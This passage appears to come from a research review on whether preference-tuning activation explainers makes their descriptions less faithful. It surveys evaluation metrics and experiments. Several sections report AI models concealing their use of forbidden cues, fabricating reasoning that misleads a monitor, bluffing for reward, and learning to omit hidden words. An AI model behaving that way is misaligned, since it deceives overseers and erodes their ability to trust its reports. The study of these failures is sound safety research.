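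Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions written from the passages that activate a feature with descriptions written from the words the feature promotes in the output. For SAE features from one part of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, the judge matched 49.2% of the passage-based descriptions and 56.5% of the word-based ones on the output score. The passage-based descriptions usually scored higher on the input score. The researchers also read both descriptions for 100 features that had passed both tests and found them similar in only 41% of cases.

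One of their comparisons shows that descriptions optimised for a single score can still do poorly on another. Transluce, a research lab, had written several descriptions for each neuron in a Llama model and kept the one with the best simulation score, a form of best-of-N selection with an automated judge. These descriptions passed the input score 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for ordinary ones, though Transluce's method also differed in other ways. On the output score, they did worse than descriptions based on output words.

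Other studies of causal effects have found similar results. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* includes an intervention score, which measures how much the probability a model assigns to a description rises after the model is given text generated with the feature amplified. Across features, this score had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, tested OpenAI's neuron descriptions and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect. For this reason, Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* treats an interventional test called ablation scoring as the gold standard. The experimenter replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and checks whether the model still behaves the same way.

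A behavioural reward therefore covers only the behaviour it tests, so an explainer could get steadily better at predicting when features fire without learning anything about what they do.

### Checking the scores themselves

The simplest way to check a scoring method is to score descriptions that should fail. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* reports that randomly assigned descriptions had a median score of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, where chance is 0.5. Descriptions of features from an untrained sparse autoencoder scored 0.55 and 0.54. Real descriptions of trained features had a median detection score of about 0.75. The scores can therefore be used to distinguish relevant descriptions from irrelevant ones, but preference tuning requires a harder distinction, between two descriptions that are both roughly right.

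van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature gets the same score twice. They scored about 250 features in each of two models, and then changed one part of the procedure at a time. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

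A value near 1 means that features keep their scores when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means that one run reveals almost nothing about the next. The results for the smaller model, Pythia-160M, were:

| Score | New random draw of passages | Different explainer | Paraphrased description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | -0.02 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

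The ten features with the best simulation scores on one set of passages overlapped with the ten best on another set from the same collection about as much as chance would predict. Average scores were much steadier. The mean detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text.

A researcher who wants to know whether preference tuning made an explainer less faithful can average scores over thousands of features, which will cancel most of the noise. But a developer who uses the same score to pick the better explanation in each pair will often pick the wrong one. Scoring both explanations on the same passages should remove some of the noise, but van der Ben and colleagues compared scores across features, so their figures can't show how much.

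The fuzzing result is the most worrying if scores are used as a training reward. Paraphrasing a description without changing its claim changed fuzzing scores so much that only about a quarter of the variation reflected stable differences between features. (This share would also be low if most features had similar fuzzing scores to begin with.) An explainer trained on fuzzing scores could gain reward by finding favourable wording, much as it could with a text-only judge.

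### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

Explainers that take in activations directly need a further check, because a correct answer might come from the input text rather than the activations. Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their text-only baseline matched the trained explainer on Llama 3.1 8B and outperformed it on Ministral 8B, where the baseline averaged 0.68, the trained explainer 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

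To test whether an explainer could succeed by recovering the text, they then trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild a passage from its activations. They passed the rebuilt text to an ordinary language model, which answered the test questions without seeing any activations. That model named a country's currency correctly 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the trained explainer, and it matched or came close to the explainer on the other five question types. This doesn't prove that explainers work by recovering the text.

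A better test uses facts that the target model knows and the explainer doesn't. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target model on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes fitted the names, so someone with a typically Italian name might come from Italy. The explainer named the country correctly 72% of the time. In the second version, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and accuracy fell to 3%. The explainer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, so it was probably guessing from the names. In the third version, they made up both the names and the attributes, and the explainer got nothing right.

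A readable, plausible answer can therefore be a stereotype based on a name. A judge who saw the name and the answer would approve, because the judge would have guessed the same thing.

Some of the failure may be due to the activations. In a later experiment with at most ten possible answers per attribute, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the target model's activations, and it was right only 18% to 38% of the time, so the facts were evidently hard to extract by any method. The study tested only Patchscopes and an explainer trained on LatentQA, so the result may not hold for later activation oracles, which have had some success at recovering secret words. Any test of a tuned explainer should still include a baseline given only the text, because otherwise a rise in accuracy might mean only that the explainer had become better at guessing.

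### What people's ratings track

Automated scores are the usual alternative to human ratings, and the case for preference tuning depends on how well the two agree. The best-known test uses models that explain their own answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measured whether an explanation lets a reader predict what the model will do on related inputs, a property called counterfactual simulatability.

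In the paper's opening example, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't often eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it says that it isn't. The explanation is coherent and its background facts are correct, but it misleads the reader about how the model behaves.

In the experiment, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered a question and explained its answer. Language models then wrote as many as ten related questions that the explanation seemed to bear on. People read the explanation and inferred how the model that wrote it would answer each question, skipping any that the explanation didn't settle. The explanation's precision is the share of these inferences that matched the model's real answers. On yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, precision ranged from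 77% to 84%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

To check the measure, the researchers forced a model to justify answers it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can identify badly wrong explanations.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent. For each input, they correlated plausibility with precision across four explanations, one for each combination of two models and two ways of prompting. The average correlation over inputs was 0.012 using Pearson's correlation and 0.021 using Spearman's rank correlation. They concluded that training on human approval may not make explanations more precise.

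Noisy ratings can't easily explain a correlation as low as 0.012. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. The standard correction for noise divides the observed correlation by the square root of 0.388, which raises it only to about 0.02. Precision was also noisy, because each value came from a handful of questions. But even if only a tenth of the variation in precision were real, correcting for both sources of noise would raise the correlation only to about 0.06.

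A more serious limitation is that all four explanations came from capable models and were probably fluent and sensible. Raters might well have noticed the forced explanations, in which case including them would have raised the correlation. However, preference tuning also compares several outputs of one capable model, so the narrow range of quality that Chen and colleagues tested is close to the range that matters for tuning.

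Many people draw a stronger conclusion from this study than a correlation of zero supports. The correlation suggests that choosing the more plausible explanation would leave precision about the same. Chen and colleagues found no sign that raters prefer the less faithful explanations, though an average correlation can't show whether the few top-rated ones are unusually bad.

The result probably makes ratings of activation explainers look more reliable than they are, since raters in this study could at least compare an explanation with what they knew about Morocco or pork.

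### Extending the test to longer outputs

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to news summaries and medical advice. A reader can't predict the exact wording of a summary, so the researchers divided each explanation into small units, such as "mentions the key event". A related input counted only if it contained every unit the explanation relied on. Precision was the share of expected units that appeared in the model's new output.

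In the human evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. The researchers suggest that models explain skills better than they explain decisions that depend on detailed knowledge, but there are at least two other possible reasons for the gap.

The medical test worked less well than the summary test. GPT-4 Turbo divided only 57% of the medical explanations into units correctly, compared with 96% for summaries, and only 52 of the 90 medical inputs it wrote contained everything they needed. The prompts also told the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract. Hardly any summary would contradict the prediction "The summary should include the key event", so the high precision here may partly come from vagueness. Activation oracles already give many answers that would fit almost any problem, and a reward based on precision alone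 could encourage more of them. Chen and colleagues anticipated this problem and also measured generality, which is higher when an explanation allows predictions about more varied inputs. But a vague explanation can also apply to a wide variety of inputs, and the summary explanations scored well on both measures.

Limpijankit and colleagues report no plausibility ratings, so their study neither repeats nor contradicts the near-zero correlation.

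### When plausible explanations are also faithful

Lu and Ma (2024) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* They studied small text classifiers that label the sentiment of a film review, the intent behind a request, or the topic of a newsgroup post. They compared six explanation methods, each of which ranks the words in the input by how much they influenced the label.

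Lu and Ma measured faithfulness by replacing the top-ranked words with blanks and recording how the classifier's confidence changed. They measured plausibility by comparing each ranking with one written by GPT-4, as a stand-in for a human expert. Shapley values and LIME, two methods that alter the input, did best on faithfulness overall and agreed well with GPT-4 on the most important words. Lu and Ma conclude that the two qualities can be complementary, and that developers could optimise for both.

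The reliance on GPT-4 weakens this conclusion. To justify using it, Lu and Ma compared its rankings with those of a single NLP researcher on about 80 examples for each classifier on the sentiment and intent tasks. The rank correlations were high, from 0.71 to 0.86. But one researcher can't show how much people differ from each other, and Lu and Ma made no such comparison for the newsgroup posts. The study therefore measures agreement with what GPT-4 treats as a sensible explanation, and no human rated any of the explanations that the six methods produced.

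The agreement was also weaker than it first appears. Shapley values and LIME shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on the two short-text tasks, but those texts averaged only seven to nine words, so two random choices of four words would share roughly 45% to 54%. Lu and Ma describe the correlations across the full rankings as weak.

In their tests, GPT-4 had no access to the classifiers' internals, but its rankings were more faithful than those of several methods that used attention weights or gradients. On newsgroup posts, one measure of how much the chosen words mattered to a BERT classifier gave 0.89 for Shapley values, 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.13 for a method based on attention. GPT-4 could do this because the classifiers mostly worked as a reader would expect. For example, the word "enjoy" makes a film review more likely to be classified as positive. Li and colleagues' text-only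 baseline succeeded for a similar reason. When a model behaves as expected, a guess based on the text can be both plausible and faithful, so a judge who rewards plausibility does no harm.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lu and Ma compared methods of very different quality on models whose behaviour was rarely surprising. Chen and colleagues compared explanations of similar quality and tested them on new inputs, where the model's behaviour often surprised the reader. Preference tuning of an activation explainer seems closer to what Chen and colleagues studied. Lu and Ma also didn't train anything, so they have no evidence on what happens when an explainer is trained to produce plausible explanations.

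### Ratings by people who can see the evidence

People's ratings agree much better with automated scores when the raters can see where a feature fires. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features*, people compared 81 descriptions with passages on which the features fired, using a four-point scale that ran from unrelated to a full description of the active tokens. Each feature's rating was the average over at least five passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two scores that take less compute had lower correlations. One measures how much a description helps a language model predict the passages (0.34), and the other compares text embeddings of the description and the passages (0.32).

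A correlation of 0.69 is high for this field, but it may overstate how useful people would be as judges in preference tuning. It comes from comparing descriptions of different features. Some features are simple and others are messy, and people and machines can agree about which are which without being able to choose the better of two descriptions of the same feature. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, compared explanations of the same input, as a judge in preference tuning does. Fuzzing agreed best with people, but van der Ben and colleagues found it the least stable score under paraphrase.

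Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared different descriptions of the same features. Six graduate students rated three descriptions for each of 100 features, once for how well they described what activates the feature and once for how well they described its effect on output. On average, the students ranked the three methods in much the same order as the automated scores. Descriptions written from activating passages were rated higher on activation than those written from output words, and descriptions that combined several kinds of evidence were rated highest on both measures. The output-based descriptions were rated slightly lower on output effects than the automated scores had suggested. The researchers suggest that people have trouble noticing subtle changes across many texts. In a separate test, the judge model was better than the human annotators at matching descriptions to text generated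 with a feature amplified.

Even when raters see evidence, the examples they are shown may make a description look better than it is. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that previous human studies asked only whether a description matched the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Such ratings can miss the same errors as simulation scoring. For example, the description "the word 'stop'" looks perfect if every example contains "don't stop" or "won't stop", even if the neuron doesn't respond to "stop" in other contexts.

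Testing a description across a neuron's full range of activations is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) budgets about $2.20 per neuron-description pair, which covers three raters and 180 inputs per neuron. The resulting correlation still has an expected error of around 20% to 25%. At that price, a preference dataset of 10,000 comparisons between two descriptions would cost about $44,000. Raters can judge the text alone in a few seconds, so developers will be tempted to leave the evidence out.

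Suppose an explainer writes eight explanations and a judge picks the one it rates highest. If ratings and faithfulness are jointly normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the chosen explanation is on average $1.42\rho$ standard deviations more faithful than a random one. At $\rho = 0.69$, the gain is nearly a full standard deviation. At $\rho = 0.02$, which is about what Chen and colleagues found, it is only 0.03. If the correlation were negative, the chosen explanation would on average be less faithful than a random one.

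The two correlations come from different systems and different kinds of comparison, so the correlation for a text-only judge of activation explanations could fall outside this range. Both were also measured on explanations that had not been optimised to please a rater. Optimising for ratings changes which explanations the judge scores, so a rating that was harmless for choosing among eight ordinary explanations may become misleading afterwards.

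## Experiments that reward explanations for how they read

The most direct test would be to tune an activation explainer on people's ratings and measure its faithfulness before and after. Searches in early December 2026 found no published experiment of this kind. The closest evidence comes from activation explainers tuned with other kinds of judge, and from models that explain their own answers.

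### Attempts on activation explainers

Bauer and colleagues have come closest. After supervised training of their activation oracles, they tried DPO to make the oracles follow instructions better, hallucinate less and answer less vaguely. A language model judged the outputs. Training was unstable and often ended in mode collapse, where a model gives much the same output whatever its input. They also found it hard to get the judge to tell good answers from bad, even with an explicit rubric.

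The theory predicts mode collapse for a text-only reward with a weak drift penalty, but DPO can collapse for other reasons, such as a badly chosen learning rate. Bauer and colleagues report no figures for these runs, don't say whether the judge had the source text, and are unsure whether their implementation was good.

Bauer and colleagues then tried Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to one prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. The rubric rewarded answers that were specific, added insight, followed instructions and weren't obviously wrong. It also included a "swap test", which checks whether the oracle's answer changes when its activations come from a different context. The tuned oracle did better on some evaluations and worse on others, and they weren't confident that it was more useful. The swap test is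 the only part of the rubric that directly involves the activations, and an oracle can pass it by giving a different false answer each time.

Zhao and colleagues measured an activation explainer before and after DPO, though their judge could check each explanation against the source text. When they rewarded the explainer only for conveying the gist of the text, its gist score rose from 0.254 to 0.363, but its score for matching the names and numbers in the source fell from 0.232 to 0.201.

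None of the rewards in these experiments measured readability, which seems to have fallen. In one run, the reward combined gist, details, and names and numbers for four rounds. The explainer's overall score for gist and detail rose from 0.389 to 0.624, while the share of highly repetitive outputs, in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats, rose from 1.5% to 36.6%. Preference tuning here made the explainer more accurate about the source text but less pleasant to read, which is the reverse of the usual worry.

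Other developers have given their judges evidence. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer to list the instructions in a target model's prompt, using a judge that had the true list. They still penalized very long and very short lists, to stop the explainer from padding with paraphrases or merging many instructions into one. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a system that builds its preference pairs from the real activations of each feature.

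Human judges might do better than the language model that Bauer and colleagues used, but an explanation can influence people even when they can see the evidence. In *DECODE* (2026), experts labelled SAE features using example passages and machine-written explanations. When the passages were ambiguous, the explanations affected what the experts looked for. One expert read the suggested explanation "missing" before reading the passages, searched them for that pattern and found few matches. The expert noticed the problem and marked the feature as needing revision, but a rater hurrying through thousands of pairs might miss it.

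### Human feedback on chatbots

The worry about human judges comes partly from work on chatbots. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback can raise people's approval of a model's answers without making the answers more correct. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, cite this work as a case of models learning to write explanations that deceive evaluators who are short of time. More time would presumably have helped those evaluators, but it would help much less if a judge saw only the text of an activation description.

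Later results are mixed. Baker and colleagues (2025) used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning throughout training, and Ferreira and colleagues report that the model learned to fabricate reasoning that misled the monitor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by McMillan and colleagues in which training on human feedback improved faithfulness in some settings.

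*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) suggests one reason why results vary. It studies an automatic reward for declaring that a statement is derivable or that a program is correct. The model gets the reward even if the declaration is false, and it doesn't need to supply a certificate, meaning evidence that a checker can verify. Models that were better at producing certificates bluffed less. If activation explainers behave similarly, rewarding confident descriptions would do the most harm on activations that the explainer can barely read.

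### Explanations that leave out a forbidden cue

Ferreira and colleagues ran the most relevant controlled experiment, using Llama 3.1 8B. The model's explanation is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They built two settings in which the prompt contains a useful cue and an instruction not to use it.

In the Math Book setting, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" containing the solution to that problem and tells the model not to use the solutions. In the BiasQA setting, the model picks a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence, such as one about a client who hears a good review of a toolmaker's service. The profession is the cue, and the prompt tells the model not to rely on stereotypes about it.

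Ferreira and colleagues tested whether the model used the cue by asking each question again with a counterfactual prompt, which replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". If the model is more accurate or more stereotyped with the cue than without it, the cue is affecting its answers, and a faithful explanation should mention this. Even before tuning, the model's accuracy on Math Book was 18.1 percentage points higher with the solution in the prompt, but the rate at which it acknowledged using the solutions differed by only 1.6 points.

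They first applied best-of-16 selection, with a public reward model of 27 billion parameters as the judge.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Math Book:** correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Explanation acknowledges the solutions | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy gap between original and counterfactual prompts | 18.8 points | 15.0 points |
| **BiasQA:** stereotyped answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
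| Explanation acknowledges the stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| Stereotype gap between original and counterfactual prompts | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |

The Math Book accuracy gain doesn't show that selection made the model depend more on the cue. Accuracy rose by 18.4 points with the solution in the prompt, but the gap between prompts with and without it shrank, so accuracy without the solution must have risen even more, from about 56% to about 79%. The reward model was evidently good at picking correct answers whether or not the prompt included the solution. Selection did leave the concealment in place, since the model still benefited from the solutions and almost never said so.

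The BiasQA result is stronger. When the reward model selected the responses, the gap between prompts with and without the profession grew by 13.3 points, while the rate of stereotyped answers without the profession stayed near 50%. The selected answers therefore depended more on the stereotype, but acknowledgements in the explanations rose by only 7 points.

For DPO, Ferreira and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training prompt and paired the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They repeated this with a second reward model of 8 billion parameters. They tested each tuned model on its most likely response and on the majority answer among 16 samples. In 7 of the 8 comparisons, the gap between the prompts widened after tuning, while the difference in acknowledgements grew by less or shrank.

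They also checked each explanation individually, counting it as unfaithful if the answer matched the cue, the explanation didn't mention the cue, and the answer no longer matched once they removed the cue. The columns headed "with test" show the results of a repair they tried.

| | Before DPO | 8B reward model | 8B, with test | 27B reward model | 27B, with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, most likely response | 24.8% | 25.7% | 22.8% | 27.2% | 23.6% |
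| Math Book, majority of 16 | 27.2% | 34.0% | 31.6% | 33.9% | 32.5% |
| BiasQA, most likely response | 13.7% | 13.2% | 7.4% | 20.8% | 12.3% |
| BiasQA, majority of 16 | 14.1% | 9.8% | 3.9% | 25.0% | 11.7% |

Tuning with the 27B reward model raised the share of unfaithful explanations in every row. Tuning with the 8B reward model raised it for Math Book but lowered it for BiasQA. The same procedure on the same questions could therefore make explanations more or less faithful, depending on the reward model. This fits the theoretical argument that the direction of the effect depends on whether true explanations get higher ratings.

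### Giving the reward model a causal test

The repair gives the reward model some evidence about what influenced the answer. If removing the cue changed the model's answer, Ferreira and colleagues added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used the solutions or relied on stereotypes, and then scored the response. The table shows the version in which they added the sentence only if the original answer matched the cue and the counterfactual answer didn't. In a simpler version, they added it whenever the two answers differed. They didn't retrain the reward model.

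Across both versions, the share of unfaithful explanations was lower than with ordinary DPO in 14 of 16 comparisons. The improvement was large for BiasQA but small for Math Book, where the majority answers remained less faithful than before tuning.

However, an activation explainer may not be able to achieve part of this improvement. The added sentence appeared on every response that depended on the cue, including those that had already admitted it, so the reward model penalised using the cue, and a tuned model could earn more reward by using it less. The BiasQA models did use it less, though acknowledgements usually rose as well. A model that explains its own answers can become more faithful by changing its behaviour to match its explanations, but an activation explainer describes another model, whose behaviour it can't change. It could satisfy a better-informed judge only by describing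 the activation more accurately or by exploiting a weakness in the judge's test.

The conflict between instruction and task also limits how far these results carry over. By design, the reward model gave higher scores to correct answers but marked them down when the explanation admitted to using the forbidden solutions. A judge would have no such reason to penalise an explainer for saying that an activation is about tax law. The closer parallel is an activation that encodes something a judge would dislike or refuse to believe, such as a plan to deceive the user. For ordinary activations, the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that a reward model reading just the text can't be relied on to favour the faithful explanation.

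### Training explanations to match human marks

In explanation-guided learning, people mark the part of each image that a classifier should use, and these marks guide its training. The classic version trains the classifier to make its explanations agree with the marks. Each explanation is a heat map that estimates how much each part of the image affected the classifier's answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether making the heat maps agree with the marks changes what the classifier relies on.

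They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained classifiers to identify the garment. They also planted shortcuts in the training images, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the correct label up to 95% of the time. A classifier could do well in training by learning the squares and ignoring the clothes. At test time they assigned the shortcuts at random, so a classifier that relied on them would do badly.

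Some of their training objectives penalised any importance the heat map placed outside the garment, or matched the map to the garment's outline. These raised a measure of plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy under random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Other objectives used the same human marks to change the training images, for example by masking everything except the garment. These raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the classifiers depend more on the garment.

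The classifiers whose heat maps improved most by human standards had therefore changed their behaviour only slightly. Even these accuracy gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each objective by its accuracy on the same test images. Dembinsky and colleagues also measured how faithful the heat maps were by altering the image and checking how the classifier's output changed. The maps did not reliably become more faithful when plausibility or accuracy improved.

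The human marks, like a text-only rating, don't depend on what the model being explained is using. But a fixed formula computes the heat map from the classifier, so training can improve the map only by altering the classifier. Training an activation explainer alters the explainer and leaves the target model unchanged. That should make it even easier to improve how explanations look without changing anything they describe, but an experiment on heat maps can't confirm this.

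### Longer explanations and more accurate ones

Preference tuning can also change the length of explanations. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) cites an analysis that found that standard DPO systematically conflates an explanation's length with its quality. A longer explanation is likely to mention more of the real reasons for an answer, but also more things that had no influence on it.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, measured this tradeoff in 75 models that explained their own answers. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. One question, given to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, was whether an older man sweeping the ground was outdoors. The model first gave a 99.8% probability that the text didn't settle the question. When the researchers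 described a building in the scene as "greyish", it gave a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the word "greyish".

Siegel and colleagues measured the share of influential words that explanations mentioned. Because a model could mention them all by repeating the whole question every time, they also counted mentions of words that had made no difference. They varied the requested length from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" to see how the two rates changed together.

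One study compared 34 pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning gave control over the length of explanations but didn't clearly improve the tradeoff. A tuned model could mention more of the influential words, but it then mentioned more of the irrelevant ones too. Larger models' explanations were consistently more faithful than those of smaller models from the same family.

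These results don't show that tuning lowers faithfulness in general. They also don't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because instruction-tuned models usually learn from written examples too, and developers train them differently. Siegel and colleagues suspect that on ordinary common-sense questions, an accurate model faces little conflict between plausible and faithful explanations. They expect more trouble where people would disapprove of a model's real reasons. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of Ferreira and colleagues, who deliberately created such a conflict. An activation explainer is likely to face both kinds of case, those with little conflict and those with more.

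Length can also distort comparisons of an explainer before and after tuning. One common faithfulness score is the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 inserted words change the answer. A concise explainer mentions 30% of these 20 and 10% of the other 980, while a wordy one mentions 80% and 60%. The difference between the rates is 20 percentage points for both, but the correlation is about 0.09 for the concise explainer and 0.06 for the wordy one, because influential words are so rare that the extra irrelevant mentions outweigh the extra relevant ones.

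A researcher using this score might conclude that tuning had made an explainer less faithful when it had mainly made the explanations longer. Siegel and colleagues propose a score that combines results across several requested lengths and doesn't depend on how rare the influential words are. Activation explainers would need a similar score, with claims about the activation in place of inserted words.

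### Rewarding disclosure directly

Cheah and colleagues turned the inserted-word test into a reward. In their example, a question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that Jordan wanted to help. With the word "secretly" added, the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take credit. Its explanation should mention "secretly" if the word changed the answer and leave it out otherwise. Each explanation earns 1 for getting this right and 0 for getting it wrong. Half of the training examples contained an influential insertion, so a model couldn't gain by always mentioning the inserted word or by never mentioning it.

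They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on this reward with GRPO. With random words, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. With hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it reached 0.664 and 0.607. The paper reports the same two figures for another test on these hints, so one pair may be a mistake, but the results for random words support the same conclusion.

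In the other test, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to report whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned this fairly well, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552 for random words. But when asked to explain an answer, they still didn't mention the influential words, and often wrote that the inserted word had made no difference. Rewarding the models for disclosing an influence did teach them to disclose it.

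The scores may overstate the gains, because an inserted word counted as influential if it had changed the model's answers before training. As training went on, the model's answers could have drifted towards these old labels, which would raise the score without improving disclosure. The learned habit was also fairly narrow. A Llama model trained on random words scored only 0.178 on hints, and Qwen showed no transfer to hints.

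Explanations became shorter too, especially when the model treated an insertion as unimportant. Cheah and colleagues point out that shorter explanations may leave out context that a person needs for oversight. The study didn't measure whether people found the explanations plausible or preferred them, so it can't show whether greater faithfulness made the explanations less readable.

An explanation's low faithfulness doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't produce a better one, which is encouraging for activation explainers. With a suitable reward, these models' explanations included much more information than they did by default. An equivalent reward for an activation explainer would alter the activation and check whether the description changed when it should. This would work only if the explainer can extract the relevant information from the activation. An activation explainer may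 receive only a single vector, whereas a model explaining its own answer has access to the whole question.

### Learning not to report

An activation explainer can also learn to leave out something true without any ratings. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on models hiding a secret word, and an oracle trained on one of these models became especially bad at naming that model's secret word.

As a control, the study took oracles trained on a model with one secret and tested them on a model with a different secret. In the clearest condition, these oracles named the hidden word 71% of the time, compared with 94% for ordinary oracles and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret as the target. Some of the loss therefore came from training on secretive models in general, but most of it was specific to the hidden word. The differences were smaller when the target models had learned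 to refuse questions about their secrets.

Bersia and Gaintseva traced the failure to the steps between reading the activation and choosing the output. The hidden word was still detectable inside the failing oracle, but the oracle's later layers ranked it lower and lower as a possible output. When they undid the fine-tuning in a band of middle layers, the oracle became more likely to name the word. The failing oracles often put high probability on a wrong word, so a reader could not tell from their answers that the hidden word was missing.

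This study didn't use preference tuning, so it can't show that ratings cause blind spots. But unlike the other controlled studies of faithfulness here, it tested activation oracles. Preference tuning could create a similar blind spot if raters consistently marked down true reports of a hidden word. A developer could check for this by training a simple classifier on the explainer's activations before and after tuning. If the classifier can still detect the word but the explainer has stopped naming it, tuning has suppressed the report.

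## Experiments that build preferences from the target model's behaviour

Preferences for DPO can come from a test of the target model instead of a text-only judge. *SAEExplainer* describes such an experiment on SAE features. Another model writes text based on each of several explanations of a feature, and the preferred explanation is the one whose resulting text activates the feature most strongly.

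### Choosing winners by whether the feature fires

The explainer is the chat version of the target model. The researchers prompt it for one clear, accurate explanation of the feature. The prompt contains a placeholder, where they add the feature's direction using the formula that Karvonen and colleagues use for activations. The explainer receives no text in which the feature fired, so it can't answer by recovering nearby words, as explainers of ordinary activations may do.

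Training has six steps:

1. The explainer learns to imitate existing descriptions of 10,000 to 40,000 features. These come from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts machine-written labels for SAE features.
2. For each of 5,000 to 10,000 new features, it writes six candidate explanations.
3. A second language model reads each candidate and writes four short texts that express it.
4. The target model processes these texts. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation anywhere in its four texts.
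5. The top-scoring candidate becomes the preferred explanation, and the best of those scoring at least 15% lower becomes the rejected one. DPO trains on these pairs with $\beta = 0.1$.
6. The tuned explainer writes new candidates, usually for the same features, and a second round of DPO starts from the result of the first.

The researchers leave out a feature if no candidate produces a strong enough activation, or if its best and worst candidates score within 10% of each other.

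*SAEExplainer* says the rejected explanations sound plausible but don't activate the feature. That may be true of many, but the selection rule doesn't guarantee it. If six candidates score 10, 9, 8, 3, 0 and 0, the rule pairs the 10 with the 8, and both activate the feature. The explainer then learns to prefer a strong trigger to a slightly weaker one, rather than a true explanation to a false one.

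Still, the reward depends on the feature as well as the text. A description of film titles can score highly for one feature and zero for thousands of others, so tuning no longer pushes every explanation towards the same wording.

The method also takes little compute. For the two smaller target models, building the preference data took three to four hours per round on a single GPU, and each round of DPO took about another hour.

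### Results on unseen features

The researchers tested 300 unseen features in each of two layers of three target models. They measured generative accuracy (here, the share of ten new sentences that raise the feature's activation above half its recorded maximum) and the input and output scores from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The table gives the results for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Source of explanations | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
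|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 31.2% | 41.7% | 70.7% |
| Neuronpedia, default labels | 33.9% | 49.0% | 69.3% |
| Neuronpedia, labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 61.3% | 71.7% |
| Neuronpedia, labels by GPT-5 | 54.5% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| *SAEExplainer* | 58.4% | 68.0% | 76.0% |

The tuned explainer had the highest generative accuracy in all six layers. The GPT-5 and Claude labels had better input scores in one layer and better output scores in another. These labels are a strong baseline because GPT-5 and Claude could read passages on which the feature fires, while the tuned explainer had only a vector. The comparison with activation oracles is less informative because Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on activations from text, not on feature directions.

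The researchers tested the Llama explainer after each training stage to measure what DPO added. The first round of DPO raised generative accuracy by 26% (presumably percentage points), the input score by 20.33 points and the output score by 5 points. The second round raised all three further. If the 26 is in points, the explainer's generative accuracy before DPO was at most about 32%, roughly the same as the default labels it had learned to imitate. Preference tuning would then account for nearly all of its advantage over those labels.

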